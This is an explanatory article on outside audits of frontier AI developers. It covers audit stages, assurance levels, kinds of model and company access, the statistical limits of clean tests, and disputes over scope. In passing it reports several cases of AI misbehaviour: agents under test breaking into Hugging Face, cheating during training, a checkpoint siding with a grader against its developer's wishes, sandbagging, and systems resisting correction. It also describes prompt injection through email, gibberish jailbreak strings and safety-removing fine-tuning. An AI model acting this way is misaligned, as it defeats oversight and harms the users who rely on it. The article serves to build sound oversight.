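# Independent Audits and Standards for Foundation Models, and the Data Needed to Measure Their Effects on Society

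## Basic terms and the origins of outside audits

In an independent audit of a foundation model, a body outside the company that built the model checks the company's claims or practices against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. The idea comes from financial accounting, where outside firms check a company's books so that investors don't have to rely on the company's own account. AI companies test their own models and publish many of the results, which buyers and governments mostly have to trust. Miles Brundage, who spent seven years at OpenAI as a policy researcher and adviser, said in January 2026 that the companies "write their own rules" for working with outside experts, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*. Brundage had just founded AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for outside audits but does not carry them out.

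A foundation model is an AI model that learns from broad data and that people can adapt to many different tasks. The same model may answer a bank's customers, write software and tutor schoolchildren. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) argues that such models are difficult to audit because one company trains the model and many others adapt it. An auditor knows what a hiring program is for, but cannot list a foundation model's uses in advance. An audit examines the developer, which is the company that trains the model.

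Frontier models are the most capable foundation models of their time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines them by performance and includes any general-purpose model no more than a year behind the state of the art. US laws and bills usually define them by computing power. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the final law, covers foundation models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), counting later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. The two definitions diverge over time because the performance threshold rises as models improve, while a fixed number of operations covers more models as training runs grow.

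### Who checks, and what the check produces

A first-party check is a developer's examination of its own model, even if a separate internal audit department does the work. A second-party check is an examination by a customer or partner, such as a bank that tests a model before paying for it. A third-party assessment is any examination by an outside body that is neither a customer nor a partner, from a single test to a full audit.

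Mökander and colleagues point out that internal auditors have the most access but run the greatest risk of collusion, and that managers can ignore their advice when it threatens the business. Outside auditors are more credible but have less access, and they are not always independent. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies*, distinguish auditors selected by the audited company from those appointed by a public body, because an auditor the company selects has an incentive to be lenient so that it will be hired again.

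Four words describe what a check produces, and people often use them interchangeably.

An evaluation is a measurement. For example, a tester might send a model 1,000 requests for dangerous help and count 994 refusals. Deciding whether that refusal rate is good enough is a separate step.

In an audit, the auditor adds that judgment by comparing the evidence with criteria. In a compliance audit, the criteria are the developer's own published rules or a legal requirement. In an adequacy assessment, the assessor judges whether those rules and safeguards are good enough to keep the risk acceptable. This is a harder question, since a developer can follow weak rules perfectly.

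Certification is a formal statement that a product or organization meets a standard, an agreed document that sets out what someone must do or measure. An audit can lead to a certificate but doesn't have to. Mökander and colleagues note that certification requires an existing standard and institutions that protect the integrity of the process.

Accreditation is formal recognition that an auditing or certifying body is itself competent and independent. For example, in January 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced that it had obtained certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, roles and procedures that govern an organization's AI work. Schellman issued the certificate, and the ANSI National Accreditation Board accredits Schellman. A certifier can hold several accreditations; BSI (2026) is accredited for the same standard by American,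 British and Dutch bodies. The certificate covers Anthropic's management system and does not show how often a particular Claude model refuses a dangerous request.

### One claim from start to finish

Stein and colleagues divide any audit into three stages: developing the methods and rules, collecting evidence, and judging that evidence and writing the report. For example, if a developer states that its new model refuses to help anyone make a nerve agent, an audit of that claim has to include all three stages.

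Nobody can audit this claim as it stands, because "help" might mean a full recipe or a page of school chemistry, and "refuses" might or might not cover a model that declines at first and complies on the fifth attempt. The auditor needs criteria, which could come from the developer's safety framework, a published document on how the company identifies, measures and limits severe risks. Suppose the developer commits in this framework that the model will refuse at least 99 percent of a defined set of requests, some of them disguised, and that chemists will decide which answers count as help. An auditor could check that. An outside standard, where one exists, could supply the threshold instead, so that the developer no longer sets the threshold for its own audit.

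Audits also differ in how much access the auditor has to the model. With black-box access, the auditor can only send requests and read the answers. Gray-box access includes some of the model's internals, such as the reasoning text it writes before it answers. White-box access includes all of them, including the weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's behavior. Brundage and colleagues also list access to versions of a model with few safeguards. Such a version is important for checking the nerve-agent claim, because a refusal can hide what information the model is able to provide. The refusals may be the main barrier if the version with few safeguards provides a great deal of useful information, but they hardly matter if it provides none.

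The auditor then sends the model 1,000 requests, and the chemists read the replies. The model refuses 994 requests, or 99.4 percent, which is above the promised 99 percent.

The auditor also has to verify what the developer has supplied, which means confirming that specific statements are true. For example, the auditor checks whether the tested model is the one the public uses, with the same filters, because results from a different model may not apply to the public one. The auditor also checks whether the developer handed over all its earlier test results or only the good ones.

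A compliance auditor can now report that the developer kept its promise. Someone assessing adequacy would also ask whether 99.4 percent is enough protection against a determined person. If each attempt had an independent 0.6 percent chance of success, a person who tried 100 times would have a 1 − 0.994^100, or about 45 percent, chance of getting at least one harmful answer. The evidence that supports a pass on compliance therefore also supports a serious worry about adequacy.

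Brundage and colleagues ask that an audit report state its scope, its conclusions and the reasoning behind them, the conditions under which the conclusions hold, its recommendations, and an assurance level, which is a degree of confidence that depends on the access and effort behind the audit. In this case, the report can conclude only that a given version of the model refused a given set of requests at the promised rate on a given date. Readers will be tempted to shorten this to "the model is safe". Financial auditors call this problem the expectations gap, the difference between what the public thinks an audit guarantees and what the auditor undertook to find out.

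What happens afterwards depends on who has power over the developer. The developer may fix the model and ask for a new test, delay the release, or withdraw the claim. Under the 2023 proposal by Mökander and colleagues, the auditor only makes recommendations and the developer decides what to do, usually without publishing the report. The engrossed Illinois text requires a large developer to publish the report within 30 days, with redactions. A customer could also leave, but only if it learns of the result.

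### Why effects on society need their own data

Even if the auditor's figure of 99.4 percent is exactly right, it isn't enough to establish whether the model has done any harm. With that refusal rate, the expected number of harmful answers is 0.3 a year if people make 50 serious attempts to get nerve-agent instructions, and 300 if they make 50,000. The auditor cannot tell from the test how many attempts people make, whether those who got an answer could use it, or whether they could have found it elsewhere.

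Impact data is data on how AI affects people and institutions once it is in use. Some of it comes from usage records, which are logs of what people ask AI systems to do. Developers hold these logs and sometimes publish them in aggregate. Some comes from incident reports, which record events where an AI system caused harm or nearly did. The rest has to come from statistics on work, schooling, energy and other things that no developer controls.

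The gap widens over time as developers change their models and the software around them, and as users find new uses for both. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks of the assessment, and they want auditors to attach conditions that cancel a finding once its assumptions no longer hold. Continuous monitoring of this kind would keep an audit current, but it would still be a check on the developer.

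Some of the largest effects involve no fault that an auditor could find. A translator may lose work because a model translates well. Mökander and colleagues use this example to show a limit of their own proposal. They think losses from automation are not necessarily a failure of the technology, and that social and political reform may address them better than audits can. Their proposal includes "impact audits", which examine how one application affects its users, other groups and the environment. But they call these audits notoriously hard to carry out, because an AI system and its surroundings change each other and because many effects come through long, indirect causal chains. Even a good impact audit of a tutoring app would measure effects on that app's pupils, but not the overall effect of AI on schools.

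### History

Outside audits of AI began with systems much narrower than foundation models. Mökander and colleagues date the field to 2014, when Sandvig and co-authors published *Auditing Algorithms*. Researchers often worked without the company's help, feeding inputs to a system already in public use and studying the outputs. In the best-known case, they found that commercial programs for classifying gender from photographs were less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. After publication, the companies quickly improved their programs, although no law required them to. It helped that the programs did one job, with answers that anyone could score as right or wrong.

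Companies meanwhile began to examine their own systems. In 2020 Raji and colleagues proposed a framework for internal audits throughout an algorithm's development, and large accounting firms, including Deloitte and KPMG, took on AI audits as paid work. New York City then passed Local Law 144, which requires independent audits of companies that use AI to inform employment decisions. These audits, too, cover a particular use of AI, with a known purpose and known people at risk.

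The 2023 proposal of Mökander and colleagues was an attempt to audit large language models, the text-producing kind of foundation model, which have no single purpose. They argued that no one audit would do and proposed three layers:

- A governance audit examines the developer as an organization: its procedures, its records of how it built the model, and who is responsible for what.
- A model audit examines the model after its initial training and before anyone adapts it. The proposal names performance, robustness against unexpected input, information security and truthfulness as things to test.
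- An application audit examines a product that uses the model, first for whether its purpose is legal and fits the model's intended use, and then for its effects over time.

In the nerve-agent case, a governance auditor would ask who set the 99 percent threshold and who can waive it. A model auditor would run the 1,000 requests. An application auditor would test whether the model still refuses when it runs inside a chemistry tutoring app, under the app's own instructions. The application auditor uses the model audit's list of weaknesses to decide where to look, the application's logs go back to the developer, and the governance auditor checks that the developer acts on them.

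"Auditing Large Language Models: A Three-Layered Approach" proposes mandatory governance and model audits for every developer of large language models, and more selective application audits. It requires outside auditors at every layer and argues that compliance checks alone would not be enough, partly because hardly any standards existed yet. The proposal draws on a review of 126 documents and more than 20 interviews, but it was not tried on a developer. The paper acknowledges that some of the available tests can prove little. For example, a high score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness with 817 questions in 38 subject areas, does not show that a model will be truthful in a specialized field. The paper leaves open who should do the auditing and how to make anyone act on the results.

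For the next few years, outside testing of the leading models in the United States remained largely voluntary. Then, in July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law firm Cooley sees the law as a sign of a broader shift from requiring developers to disclose information to requiring outside verification (*Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026).

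California followed on September 9 with two laws, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). One sets criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are officially recognized private bodies that assess AI developers. The other requires a state registry of AI auditors by January 2029. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system for IVOs, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by the Transparency Coalition, a campaign group.

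The new rules emphasize compliance. California's laws define a covered audit as an assessment of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, so an auditor could satisfy the definition without judging whether a 99 percent refusal rate is good enough. OpenAI supported both Californian laws. Xinhua reported that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them, arguing that national and international AI standards were still developing and that a separate Californian regime could fragment regulation further.

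## What an audit examines and how confident it can be

The nerve-agent audit described above tested one claim about one model. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge the whole company, and their paper sets out what such an audit would examine and how much confidence it could support. They say this kind of auditing does not yet exist, though they count a few recent assessments as first steps. Their plan is for companies that keep their model weights private. Models with public weights raise different problems, since anyone can copy them.

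### Four kinds of risk and three things to examine

The framework concentrates on harms that can be linked directly to something a company did or failed to do. It sorts them into four categories:

- Intentional misuse is the use of a model by people who mean harm, for example to carry out cyberattacks, commit fraud or develop weapons.
- Unintended system behavior includes accidents, such as an AI agent permanently deleting critical files. It also includes loss of control, where people can no longer monitor or correct a system, or the system resists their attempts to do so.
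- Information security concerns theft of model weights, research or customer data, and sabotage of the models themselves.
- Emergent social phenomena arise from the way people and AI systems interact. Emotional dependence on a chatbot is one example, and psychosis that a chatbot brings on or feeds is another.

In each category, the auditor verifies the company's claims and compares its systems and practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

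To look for gaps in this list, Brundage and colleagues reviewed the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures. The four categories covered every entry except those about other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, and those without very significant harm. This is a weak test of completeness, because people only file a report when they notice an event. If doctors slowly lost the ability to read scans without AI, for example, there might never be a specific event to report.

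The auditor looks for these risks in three places, which the paper calls lenses. The first is the company's models and systems, including the filters, instructions and security software around each model. A developer usually has many models and systems at once, some unfinished and some for internal use only.

Computing hardware is on the list because it can reveal activity that nobody mentioned. If thousands of chips ran for three months and no project in the company's records accounts for them, the company may have trained a model in secret. Or it may have lost track of what its staff were doing, which is also a bad sign.

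The last lens is governance, which covers who makes decisions about safety, who can overrule them, how the company responds to incidents, and whether staff cut corners. Knowing this helps the auditor decide how far to trust the other evidence. For example, a reassuring safety report is weaker evidence if its writer's bonus depended on the release date.

### Right about a part, wrong about the company

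An auditor can be right about everything in the audit and still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, judging the whole by only one part. It happens easily because the part that is simplest to inspect is often not the riskiest. They describe four forms of this error.

Portfolio blindness is the error of auditing only a company's most visible or best-behaved system. Suppose an auditor tests a company's public chatbot and correctly reports that it refuses 99.4 percent of nerve-agent requests. The company also supplies a drug manufacturer with a version with most of its chemistry filters switched off, and its researchers use a stronger model with access to the company's code. The 99.4 percent figure gives no information about either of these systems.

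In practice, assessments often cover only a small part of a company's portfolio. According to the digest *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI reported in August 2026 on a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which Google had described as the fastest and cheapest in its family. The partners published their method but no safety score, so the pilot gave the public no evidence about the safety of that model or any of Google's larger ones.

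Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deceptive behavior, has argued that outside assessors should examine checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Outsiders normally test only the final version, and a bad tendency could appear midway through training and disappear from view by then. Apollo studied checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model, after training them further itself. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* recounts that in one scenario, which involved breaking a promise, a late checkpoint sided with the grader against the developer's wishes 87 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for an earlier checkpoint. This shows that versions from the same run can behave very differently, but not that any released model is hiding something.

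Configuration drift occurs when the model stays the same but the system around it changes. Suppose chemistry students complain that the chatbot refuses their homework questions, and the company relaxes a filter a week after the audit. The refusal rate for dangerous requests drops from 99.4 to 97 percent, so five times as many succeed, even though the model's weights are identical. New instructions, a new search tool or a rule that sends some users to a cheaper model can have similar effects.

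In the third form, components that are safe separately become unsafe when combined. Consider an office assistant built from two AI agents, one that reads incoming email and one that makes payments. An auditor who tests them separately finds no problem, because the email agent cannot make payments and the payment agent obeys only instructions from inside the company. When the company connects them, a stranger can hide a payment instruction in an email, and the email agent will pass it on as an internal message. Testing only the model could also make an auditor too pessimistic, because a model with alarming abilities may pose little risk behind strong controls.

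The fourth form, boundary mismatch, occurs when a company secures its product better than its model weights. Suppose it checks customers' identities, limits their requests and watches for abuse, but forty engineers can each copy the weights from an internal server without anyone else's approval. A thief with one engineer's password can run the model elsewhere without the company's filters and train it to stop refusing requests. The refusal rate in the audit report would not apply to that retrained model. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have already stolen research from at least two frontier AI companies.

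The terms of an engagement can also limit what an auditor examines. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI and reconstructed the agents' message board from about 1,300 transcripts. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* reports that the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behavior arose during training. OpenAI published its own analysis, which found rising rates of complex cheating in a training run that contributed to the model responsible. There is therefore independent evidence of what the agents did, but the explanation of how the behavior arose comes only from OpenAI.

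Brundage and colleagues accept audits that focus on one component, as long as the report lists the assumptions under which that component is representative of the company.

### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much a reader can rely on an audit. The dates in the table are their estimates from January 2026, and those for the two highest levels depend on large investments starting soon.

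| Level | Duration | Access | Main methods | What it can rule out | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with filters on and off; the model's reasoning text; a few internal documents | Tests for dangerous abilities; limited attack testing; interviews with key staff | Dangers that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Feasible, with early pilots done |
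| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Gray-box access to key systems; samples of logs and training data; computing and decision records; staff in several departments | Repeating some of the company's own tests; extensive attack testing; confirming that the audited model is the one in use | Carelessness; selective reporting of good results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Early to mid-2026 |
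| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; internal safety communications; authority to examine anything | Continuous monitoring; review of major decisions as they happen; full accounting of computing power | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | As for AAL-3, plus tamper-evident logs and short-notice access to buildings | Several independent teams; unannounced inspections; hardware checks; attacks on the monitoring itself | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Possibly late 2027 |

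A high level means high confidence in the conclusion, whatever the conclusion is. An auditor could establish at AAL-3 that a company's safeguards are very poor.

The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It cites METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk as one of the first AAL-1 audits. In some other fields, AAL-1 work would not count as an audit, because the auditor relies so heavily on the company's own statements. The paper gives a very uncertain guess of $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit and $1 million or more for an AAL-2 audit. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year.

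The lower two levels are better at catching mistakes than lies, because the company controls most of what the auditor sees. At AAL-1 the auditor accepts most of the company's statements at face value. At AAL-2 the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, but samples it and assumes that the sample is representative. Say a company has run 50 safety tests and botched five of them through carelessness. An auditor who repeats ten tests chosen at random has about a 69 percent chance of picking at least one of the botched five. But if the company knows about the five and leaves them off the list it gives the auditor, no sample from that list will include them.

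AAL-3 auditors can check the company's account against evidence that is harder to falsify. A major training run needs a lot of computing power, so a run missing from the company's list should show up as a gap in the computing records. This works only if the monitoring equipment is sound and at least one auditor is honest and competent. At AAL-4, auditors assume a well-funded opponent is trying to cheat, and test the monitoring itself.

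The idea for AAL-4 comes from arms control. Brundage and colleagues think governments may one day need such audits to verify an AI safety agreement between the United States and China. They call AAL-4 infeasible today and AAL-3 very difficult at best. Even at AAL-4, auditors could miss a completely new method of evasion.

### What a clean test can prove

Even with full access to an honest company, an auditor can run only a finite number of tests. In the nerve-agent audit, the model failed on 6 of 1,000 requests, and the company had promised a failure rate of at most 1 percent. If the promise covers only those 1,000 requests, the company met it. But if the auditor drew them from a larger set, the result depends partly on chance. A model that fails on exactly 1 percent of the larger set would fail six times or fewer in about 13 percent of such tests. To be 95 percent confident that the true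 rate is below 1 percent, the auditor could accept no more than four failures in 1,000 requests.

What if there are no failures at all? Let p be the chance of failure on each test, and let the tests be independent. The chance that all n tests pass is then (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which a perfect result would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

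After 3,000 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, or 100,000 failures a day at 100 million conversations a day. The real number may be far lower, or zero, but the auditor cannot tell from these tests. To bring the bound down to 100 failures a day, the auditor would need 3 million tests without a failure. At one minute per answer, a person would need 50,000 hours to judge them. An automatic grader would be faster but would make mistakes, and if it recognized only half of the failures, the bound would double to 6/n.

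The tests must also be independent, but large test sets often contain many versions of the same question. Suppose the 3,000 tests are 30 questions, each worded in 100 ways, and the wording almost never changes the result. The auditor then has about 30 independent tests, and the upper bound is close to 10 percent.

Even these figures are optimistic when users are adversarial. The formula holds only if the tests are a random sample of what people will send, but someone who wants a harmful answer searches for requests that work. Suppose a strange phrasing defeats the safeguards every time and appears in one of every million ordinary requests. An auditor who runs 3,000 random tests has a 99.7 percent chance of missing it. Once somebody posts the phrasing on a forum, everyone who copies it will get past the safeguards, however low the average failure rate is.

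For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to work like penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their systems. These testers look for unexpected weaknesses and combine small ones, whereas a checklist would treat each one separately. A successful break-in proves that a weakness exists, but a failed attempt gives no bound equivalent to 3/n, because the result depends on the testers' skill and how long they had. A model might also behave differently when tested. At AAL-2, auditors would look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability.

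### Following weak rules faithfully

An audit is also only as useful as its criteria. A company's safety framework might have three rules about biological weapons. Before releasing a new model, the company will give it a test of 200 written questions. If the model answers fewer than half correctly, the company may release it without extra safeguards. The company will repeat the test once a year.

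In March a new model scores 45 percent on a test, and the company releases it. In June the company connects the model to a search engine and a library of scientific papers. With these tools the model would score 70 percent, but the next test is not due until the following March.

A compliance auditor arrives in September and finds that the company ran the test before the release, scored it correctly, applied the threshold and has kept to its schedule. The auditor gives the company a clean report in which every statement is true.

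Someone assessing adequacy would ask why new tools don't trigger a new test, whether written questions can measure practical help in a laboratory at all, and who chose the threshold of one half and on what evidence. They would also consider dangers that the framework doesn't mention, which a check of the company's compliance with its own rules would miss.

Brundage and colleagues ask for both kinds of check. They want auditors to be able to define their own measures and criteria, not just validate the ones the company selected. But their appeal to industry best practice has the weakness that if every developer repeats its tests once a year, doing the same is enough to meet the benchmark, however fast a developer's products change.

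The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for frontier AI developers, describes outside assessment more narrowly. It says third parties can "confirm evaluations or claims on critical safety capabilities and mitigations" where appropriate. The developer decides when that is appropriate if participation is voluntary.

Auditors have good reason to begin with compliance. Two auditors who apply the same written rule should reach the same result, and a company can point to the text if an auditor gets it wrong. Whether the rules are adequate depends on how much risk is acceptable, and an auditor has no special authority to decide that for everyone else. But audits that check only compliance give companies a reason to write modest rules, since they could fail an audit by breaking an ambitious promise.

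### The dispute over scope

People also disagree about which harms an audit should cover. Brundage and colleagues use four categories, which are broader than most company policies and laws. They found that major developers' policies only partly covered emergent social phenomena, such as emotional dependence. Two state laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, did not cover this category at all. Information security was the only category that the company policies, the state laws and the European Union's code of practice all covered in full.

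The framework still leaves out structural effects, which are changes in society as a whole. The paper's examples are the gradual loss of skills as people leave analytical work to AI, the transformation of the economy, and greater harm from power cuts because so much of society depends on AI. The authors don't oppose auditing for such risks, and they think transparency rules for companies could make them easier to understand. But people may lose skills through years of using several companies' products, and an auditor inside one of those companies could not tell how much of the loss that company had caused.

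The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US nonprofit that works on civil rights and liberties in technology, is more worried about harms that people already experience. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026, describes eight factors that outside assessment needs in order to work. It opens by warning that a badly designed system could miss the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is New York City's law on audits of hiring tools. In CDT's view, lawmakers seem to have drawn that law too narrowly to change employers' behavior much. The law covers discrimination, which people already experience, so including such a harm in an audit's scope is not enough.

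CDT also observed that industry proposals mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights and liberties, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). OpenAI, for instance, supports the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that would place outside evaluators inside AI companies. CDT warned of capture, in which the people who check an industry come to serve it, and of "regulatory moats", rules that established companies can afford and newcomers cannot. The estimated costs of an audit lend some support to the second concern, since $600,000 would be a minor expense for a company with billions in revenue but might strain a start-up.

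The framework has no separate category for discrimination. A model that ranks job applicants unfairly would have to count as unintended system behavior, which the paper defines in terms of behavior that could plausibly cause large-scale harm. So an auditor could reasonably include or exclude biased hiring.

One argument for giving audits a narrow scope is that measurement is difficult. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* acknowledges that it is notoriously hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure, and that there is little agreement about the key risks. An auditor can at least give a definite answer to one well-defined question, but a long list of vaguely defined harms would produce many findings that nobody could check. Bogen (2025) warned in *Assessing AI* that words such as "auditing" and "evaluation" could lose their meaning unless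 the specific goals became clearer.

It might also make sense to reserve expensive audits with confidential access for questions that nobody else can answer. Only someone with that access can find out whether a company stores its weights securely or what a model can do without its safeguards. Outsiders can study some everyday harms without it, as they did with the programs that classified gender from photographs. Before she worked for Meta and then CDT, Bogen co-wrote research on how Facebook's ad delivery system could produce biased results. The argument for reserving audits is weaker for chatbots, because harms such as emotional dependence develop in private conversations that outside researchers cannot see.

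A narrow audit is also easy to misuse. A reader may take a clean report on weapons and hacking as a verdict on the whole product. Brundage and colleagues say one benefit of audits is that businesses could use them to show they took reasonable care when adopting an AI system. But suppose a rejected job applicant sues an employer over biased screening, and the employer presents an audit that covered only catastrophic misuse. The audit would be irrelevant to the complaint but might still impress a court. Such misuse would be harder if audit reports listed the harms that were not examined.

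Broader audits would not by themselves change how companies behave. In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) points out that audits produce information, which other people then have to understand and act on. Bogen said in September that outside testers cannot change companies' behavior "without a complementary suite of tools". One possible tool is mandatory fixes when a model fails, and Broadband Breakfast listed whether to combine them with audits among the open questions for the next Congress.

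## What auditors need access to

An auditor's conclusions depend on what the developer lets the auditor see. In the nerve-agent audit, nobody could tell from the replies alone whether the model lacked the chemistry information or had it but didn't output it. To find out, the auditor needs other kinds of access, each of which poses some risk to the developer.

### Access to the model

With access only to a model's outputs, an auditor can test whether the model will do a particular thing when asked. A developer who gives this access risks little more than a bad result. Anyone can test a released model this way, but by then the public is also using it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, add that the product's filters can hide what the model is able to do, and that limits on requests may leave too small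 a sample.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an auditor who can read this text has a better chance of telling a refusal from a lack of knowledge. If a model works out how to make a nerve agent and then replies that it doesn't know, only the reasoning would show the auditor that it does. This evidence is imperfect, because the reasons models give for their decisions often don't match how they made those decisions, as *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) notes. Developers who share the reasoning also risk a competitor obtaining it and training a model on it.

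An auditor may also see the model's probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose a harmful reply would begin with four particular tokens, to which the model gives probabilities of 1, 10, 5 and 20 percent. The chance of that opening is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2, or 1 in 100,000. An auditor who sees only outputs would have to send the request about 300,000 times to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it once. With the probabilities, the auditor can calculate the chance of that opening by running the text through the model once. This calculation covers only one wording, so the total chance of a harmful reply could be much higher. Charnock and colleagues warn that outsiders might also use the probabilities to work out the model's size and architecture.

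A developer usually trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and also runs separate filters that block some requests and replies. An auditor can see how well the model refuses on its own by switching the filters off. To estimate what the model can do, the auditor needs a "helpful-only" version, which was never trained to refuse. Such a version is dangerous if misused, and Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses one to help with a cyberattack.

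A model may have abilities that nobody has found. An auditor can look for them by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. Fine-tuning can also show what a thief or a customer could achieve by retraining the model. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers undid almost all of a language model's safety measures with a small number of harmful examples. The auditor must choose the examples carefully, because if they teach the model nerve-agent chemistry, the result won't show what it knew before. If the examples and settings leaked, other people could use them to defeat the safeguards.

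With full access, an auditor can read the model's weights and its activations (the numbers it computes as it handles a request). The auditor can also calculate gradients, which measure how a small change to an input or an internal value would change the output. The auditor can use the gradients to search for strange phrasing that might defeat the safeguards, instead of guessing.

Activations can also help an auditor show that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that panders to its users' political views. By comparing replies to conservative and liberal users, an auditor can find cases of pandering but cannot rule it out. An auditor with access to the activations can train a simple program to guess the user's politics from the model's internal state. If the program does no better than chance, the model is probably not adapting to the user's politics, though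 the auditor may have built a poor program. Giving auditors this access also exposes the developer to theft of the whole model.

The usual labels for levels of access (black-box, gray-box and white-box) mean different things in different papers. Charnock and colleagues count seeing a model's reasoning text as black-box access and ordinary fine-tuning as gray-box access, while Casper and colleagues list fine-tuning only under white-box access or its near equivalent. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), gray-box access means having a system's logs and instructions but none of the model's internals. An audit report therefore needs to list exactly what the auditor could access.

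### Access to the company

An auditor who has a model's weights still doesn't know how the model was developed or what the developer knew about it. Access to training data, code, documents and internal test results would help, and Casper and colleagues call this kind of access "outside-the-box".

An auditor with access to the training data can check whether the developer removed what it said it had, such as papers on nerve agents, and whether the data contains the test questions. Researchers who examined widely used public datasets found hateful material and child-abuse content that others had overlooked. Developers worry that sharing their data would let competitors copy how they select it. Charnock and colleagues describe several levels of disclosure, from a list of excluded topics, to the share of the data that could serve both peaceful and harmful purposes, to supervised searches of the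 data by the auditor.

Logs record what a system did in use, and can include customers' private conversations. A business that builds an AI agent on another company's model may have the agent's instructions and a record of every tool it used, which an investigator could use to reconstruct why the agent deleted a file, for example. An outside regulator who arrives after an incident typically has only the outputs, according to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, and needs the model owner's cooperation to get anything more.

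Internal documents are the best evidence of what a developer knew and when. They also save effort, because an auditor who has read the company's test results can look for what those tests missed. The least a developer can offer is a yes-or-no statement. Charnock and colleagues mention that OpenAI once told METR that its findings did not contradict OpenAI's own results. With the full reports, METR could have judged whether OpenAI had tested well. But full reports may contain sensitive details, such as particular pathogens or ways around the safeguards.

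The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) acknowledges that documents describe how a system should work, which may differ from how it works in practice. Auditors can discover any difference by interviewing staff. An engineer might mention, for example, that the person who must approve every filter change has been on leave since May. The company also has less control over what staff say in interviews than over what it puts in documents.

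Auditors can use records of computing use to detect a hidden training run and to check smaller claims. If a company says it tried for weeks to draw out a model's dangerous abilities, the records should show the computing time. But a competitor who saw the records might be able to estimate the size and release date of the company's next model.

### Are outputs enough?

When Casper and colleagues wrote their paper, outside audits of leading private models relied mainly on the models' outputs. Google had argued to the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as input-output testing. Casper and colleagues called this claim unsubstantiated and argued that auditors need more than outputs.

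Auditors who can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs cannot test every possible input, because there are far too many. They have to guess which inputs matter, and their results depend on those guesses. They also cannot test a filter separately from the model behind it. A developer that learns the test questions can correct the replies to those questions without fixing the underlying fault.

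Some of the evidence comes from attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, leading models in 2023. Researchers used the gradients of a model with public weights to construct strings of text that look like gibberish to people, and found that these strings also worked against the private models. Someone typing ordinary requests would almost never find such a string. But the researchers did not need the private models' weights, so a black-box auditor could use the same method.

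The paper reviews earlier research, some of it on image models, where gradients are easier to use than with text. It does not compare two audits of the same model with different levels of access. In *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), mathbabe, who practices black-box auditing, dismissed the paper as an academic view of work mostly done outside universities.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues in more detail for auditing outputs. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and points out that the results reflect how the system behaves in practice, whatever its internal design. Black-box access also carries fewer risks for the developer. The paper does not settle when an auditor needs more access.

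Newer experiments support the narrower claim that deeper access turns up more problems. Charnock and colleagues, including Casper, cite 2025 studies by Che et al. and Hofstätter et al. as evidence that attacks on a model's internals can uncover dangerous abilities or behavior that input-output tests miss. They list the Che et al. study among research on models with public weights, so it is good evidence about the methods but doesn't show how often deeper access would have changed the conclusion of an audit of a private frontier model.

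How much access an auditor needs also depends on the claim they are testing. Access to a model's outputs is enough to prove that it can produce a harmful reply, but not that it can't. White-box access can't prove that either, but it gives the auditor better tools for the search, so finding nothing is stronger evidence.

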